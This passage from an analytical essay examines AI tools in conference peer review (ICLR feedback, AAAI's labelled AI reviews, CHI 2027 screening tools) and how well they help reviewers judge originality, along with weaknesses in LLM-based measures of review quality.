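Thakkar and colleagues sorted the suggestions into five types. Nearly half asked reviewers to clarify a concern about methods, and the next most common type asked for specific analyses, baselines or references. The others concerned figures and format, limitations and implications, and proofs. No type covers originality specifically, although a request for references can improve a remark about it. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which a reviewer complained that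 a paper ignored several earlier studies, and the tool asked which aspects of those studies the authors should discuss or compare.

If a reviewer called the imaginary flood-forecasting paper "not novel", such a tool could prompt the reviewer to name the earlier model that did the same thing. If the reviewer never mentioned originality, the tool would give no feedback on it, because Thakkar and colleagues designed it not to suggest new points. The tool could even reduce the share of the report devoted to originality, since most of its suggestions are for the reviewer to write more about methods.

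ACL Rolling Review may offer something similar. Its *ARR Reviewer Guidelines* list a tool called REVAS under the step where reviewers check their reviews for common faults, such as calling a paper "not novel" without support.

Chen and colleagues surveyed 51 reviewers who had used the ICLR tool. Of these, 56.9% had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial, so the respondents were probably more receptive than most reviewers. One described the result as "Some language changes, but not my decisions". Another ignored the feedback because it concerned only how the review was expressed. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise (a correlation of −0.30). They probably know the earlier literature best, so a tool meant to improve judgements of originality would have to offer them more than advice on phrasing.

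### An AI review beside the human ones

For its 2026 conference, AAAI added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues built the system and describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). It examined each paper in five steps: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code when checking evaluations and correctness, and search the web when assessing significance. It then combined the findings into a draft, which it criticised and revised. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and they replaced no human reviewer. The system produced them all within a day, for less than $1 per paper.

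Authors, reviewers and chairs submitted 5,834 questionnaires, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human ones for identifying technical errors (by 0.67), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61), suggesting improvements to presentation (0.54) and research design (0.49), and being thorough (0.48). Respondents also rated them more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38), contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

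These averages depend on who answered. Authors supplied 65% of the questionnaires about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors judge their reviewers more harshly than fellow reviewers and chairs do, human reviews will look worse for that reason alone. Biswas and colleagues did find larger differences among authors than among reviewers and chairs. People also chose whether to respond, and those with strong feelings about AI reviews had more reason to.

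In 320 written comments on the pilot, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews often failed to assess a paper's novelty, significance and impact accurately, and nitpicking was another frequent complaint. Among reviewers and chairs, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Respondents thus valued the AI reviews most for technical checks and trusted them least to assess a paper's contribution.

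Unlike a reviewer's private use of a chatbot, a labelled AI review lets the area chair know which criticisms came from a model. But it can't ensure that the human reviewers cover what it misses. A reviewer who sees that the AI review covers the experiments might concentrate on the idea, or might decide that the paper has had enough scrutiny.

### Searching the literature for earlier work

The significance step in AAAI's system comes closest to an originality check, since it searches for earlier work and assesses how the paper relates to it. Biswas and colleagues tested each step by having an LLM insert flaws into accepted papers from the previous year's conference. The system reviewed every altered paper, and another LLM judged whether the review identified the flaw. For comparison, they had a model review the papers from a single prompt.

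| Type of flaw | Number inserted | Found with a single prompt | Found by the dedicated step | Found in the final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |

The dedicated step doubled the detection rate for flaws in a paper's significance, so it helps to tell a model to look for them and let it search. But significance is the only type for which the final review did worse than the dedicated step. The step found 82 flaws and the final review mentioned 69, so the system lost at least 13 when it turned its findings into a report. Chance may explain part of the drop, but it still suggests that the system could be improved simply by showing reviewers the significance findings separately,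 instead of having a model select which ones to include in the review.

A detection rate of 45% or 53% for inserted flaws doesn't show how accurately the system judges originality. "Significance" covers a paper's importance as well as its relation to earlier work, and an LLM-made flaw in a published paper may be easier or harder to spot than an old idea presented as new. The test also counts only the flaws the system found, so it doesn't measure how often the system wrongly calls a new idea old, the error that would hurt unusual papers most.

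Biswas and colleagues also instructed the search step to cite only published work from relevant venues. This guards against poor sources, but in machine learning the closest earlier work may be a recent preprint, which this instruction would exclude. A search tool is safest when it gives the reviewer candidate papers to read. For example, it might find the radar-based model that the flood paper resembles, and the reviewer would then decide whether adding optical images is a real advance.

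### What CHI leaves to people

CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, has divided the work differently. It received 6,730 complete submissions for 2026, and for 2027 its chairs want software to do narrow tasks around the review. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists four tools, and CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process* explains where they fit in the process. An associate chair at CHI does roughly the job of an area chair.

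| Tool | What it does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Finds missing details, such as reviewers' identifiers or too few topic labels | Authors correct the submission |
| Matching | Suggests three reviewers by comparing topics with expertise | The associate chair accepts them or finds others |
| Desk-reject support | Flags problems such as author names left in the paper | Chairs check each flagged paper |
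| Rubric report | Assesses whether a paper has a realistic chance of acceptance | The associate chair reads the paper, and two more senior chairs must confirm a rejection |

No AI system decides whether CHI accepts or rejects a paper. Cox and colleagues justify the tools by arguing that people and software fail in different ways. They point to GPTZero, which found references to publications that apparently don't exist in NeurIPS and ICLR papers that human reviewers had passed. They acknowledge that a "human in the loop" is a safeguard only if it is clear what that person should do when they disagree with the software.

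Of the four tools, matching may help most with assessing originality, even though it doesn't evaluate the paper, because a reviewer who knows the subfield is more likely to know the closest earlier work. Authors use CHI 2027's *Paper keyword selector* to label their topic, their method and exactly one primary type of contribution, and these labels guide the matching. Closer expertise may also have a drawback, since the evaluators in Boudreau and colleagues' grant experiment were harsher on proposals near their own field.

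The rubric report covers originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity, but it focuses on whether the evidence supports the claims, which is closer to soundness. If it suggests rejection, the associate chair reads the paper together with the assessment before forming a judgement, so the assessment may anchor the chair's view. Wrongly flagging an unusual paper also has worse consequences than passing a weak one, because the weak paper still gets a full review, while the unusual paper depends on the chair disagreeing with the tool.

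It is unclear how CHI will use this report. The process page describes it as part of the screening, but Cox and colleagues label it "not used in CHI 2027 peer review". Both could be true if "peer review" means only the stage after screening, or the chairs may have changed their plans.

Chairs can screen papers for contribution without software. CHI 2026 (2025) encouraged chairs to look for papers that cited too little literature for their novelty to be evaluated, or that contributed far too little for their length, and allowed chairs to reject such papers before full review. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a stricter separation, in which people and AI have distinct roles and supervise each other but do not collaborate. This could protect a reviewer's independent reading of the paper, but it has not been trialled.

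### Asking about the contribution

Changing a review form is easier than building a review system, and forms seem to influence reports. ICLR's removal of its novelty box, for example, may explain much of the drop in remarks on originality that Wu and colleagues found. It is less certain that reviewers also thought less about originality. An LLM can fill a box headed "novelty" as easily as one headed "summary", so restoring the box might bring back remarks on originality without getting reviewers to judge it themselves.

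On CHI 2027's form, reviewers have to state the paper's contribution to the field as well as summarize the paper, partly so that the committee can see whether they agree on what the contribution is. If one reviewer of the flood paper says the contribution is the combination of radar and optical images and another says it is a new collection of flood photographs, the associate chair knows that they have judged different things. Agreement is harder to interpret because both reviewers may have taken their statements from an LLM.

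The form then treats originality and novelty as separate criteria. Under originality, reviewers say what new ideas or approaches the paper introduces. Under novelty, they say whether the paper covers prior work adequately and is new enough compared with the state of the art. Novelty is harder to address with a stock phrase because a proper answer has to mention other papers.

Some venues, such as NeurIPS, also adjust the standard to the type of paper. This can keep reviewers from faulting a careful evaluation of known methods for proposing nothing new, or rejecting a bold idea for lack of experiments, provided they apply the standard for that type and not their usual one.

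NeurIPS 2025 used a separate originality rating, which at least prevents reviewers from leaving originality out. Reviews would be more informative if reviewers also had to name the closest earlier work and say what the paper adds. An area chair could check such an answer in a few minutes, and would learn more from two reviewers who named different papers than from two ratings of 3.

A conference could also ask reviewers to describe a paper's contribution, name the closest earlier work and rate the paper's originality before they see any comments from an official AI tool. The form would keep these first answers so the conference could see what reviewers changed afterwards. ICLR's feedback tool followed roughly this order, because reviewers had to submit a full review before receiving feedback. The share of reviewers who then changed a score was only 0.6 percentage points higher among those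 selected for feedback than among those who were not.

That result is encouraging but doesn't show whether the order matters, since no group at ICLR saw the feedback before writing. The AAAI pilot and the ICML 2026 trial did not test this either, and none of the three compared forms with and without an originality rating. Asking for the reviewer's view first also can't stop a reviewer from consulting a private chatbot before opening the form. It would work best for reviewers who want to judge for themselves but might otherwise read the AI's comments first for convenience.

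### Why better reviews are hard to recognise

To find out whether any of these changes works, a conference needs a way to tell a better review from a better-written one. Many researchers now use LLMs to rate reviews, but those ratings often depend on wording. *Judging a Review by its Cover* used LLMs to produce 4,044 rewrites of 674 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, preserving the reviews' judgements and arguments. It then scored the originals and the rewrites with 29 metrics meant to measure a review's content. When people checked 50 pairs, they marked the original and the rewrite as giving authors equivalent feedback in 94% of annotations.

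Of the 29 metrics, 23 gave the rewrites significantly different scores. The study treats an average change as negligible if it is smaller than 0.2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of *d*, a rewrite's score minus the original's. Only seven metrics were stable by that standard, including one whose change was significant. The table shows four examples.

| Metric | Scale | Average change after rewriting | Limit for a negligible change |
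|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0 to 5 | +0.383 | 0.082 |
| Analytical depth, compared with a human review | 1 to 10 | −1.192 | 0.156 |
| Novelty and significance, compared with a human review | 1 to 10 | −0.265 | 0.241 |
| Criticism | 0 to 1 | +0.017 | 0.039 |

LLM rewriting raised scores on most of the affected metrics but lowered them on the five that compare each review with a human-written one. A conference could therefore conclude that LLM polishing makes reviews better or worse, depending on the metric it chose. The stable metrics mostly measure concrete things, such as criticism or suggestions that authors can act on. Some of the score changes may reflect real differences between the reviews, because a few rewrites probably altered the content. A second LLM judge led to the same classification for 24 of the 29 metrics, so the problem isn't specific to one model.

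People also tend to rate longer reviews higher. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes the NeurIPS experiment in which evaluators gave padded reviews an average score of 4.29 and the originals 3.73. Padding raised ratings on every criterion, most of all coverage. This casts some doubt on the blind comparison at ICLR, where revised reviews were usually longer than the originals, and on the area chairs' ratings in Kim and colleagues' trial. *WarrantScore* (2026) suggests scoring how well a reviewer's evidence supports each claim, and tests review metrics on padded reviews to see whether length alone changes the result.

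Studies may also disagree about AI reviews partly because they use different measures. King and Worthington cite two recent comparisons at medical journals. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews came from AI. They rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria. The first comparison examined the points raised, while the second relied on editors' ratings, which good prose can influence.

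For originality, it would be more useful to record whether a review names a specific earlier work and explains how the paper differs from it than to count sentences or assign a general quality score. An LLM could probably record this reliably, since it is a concrete feature of the text. Someone who knows the field would still have to decide whether the reviewer named the right earlier work.
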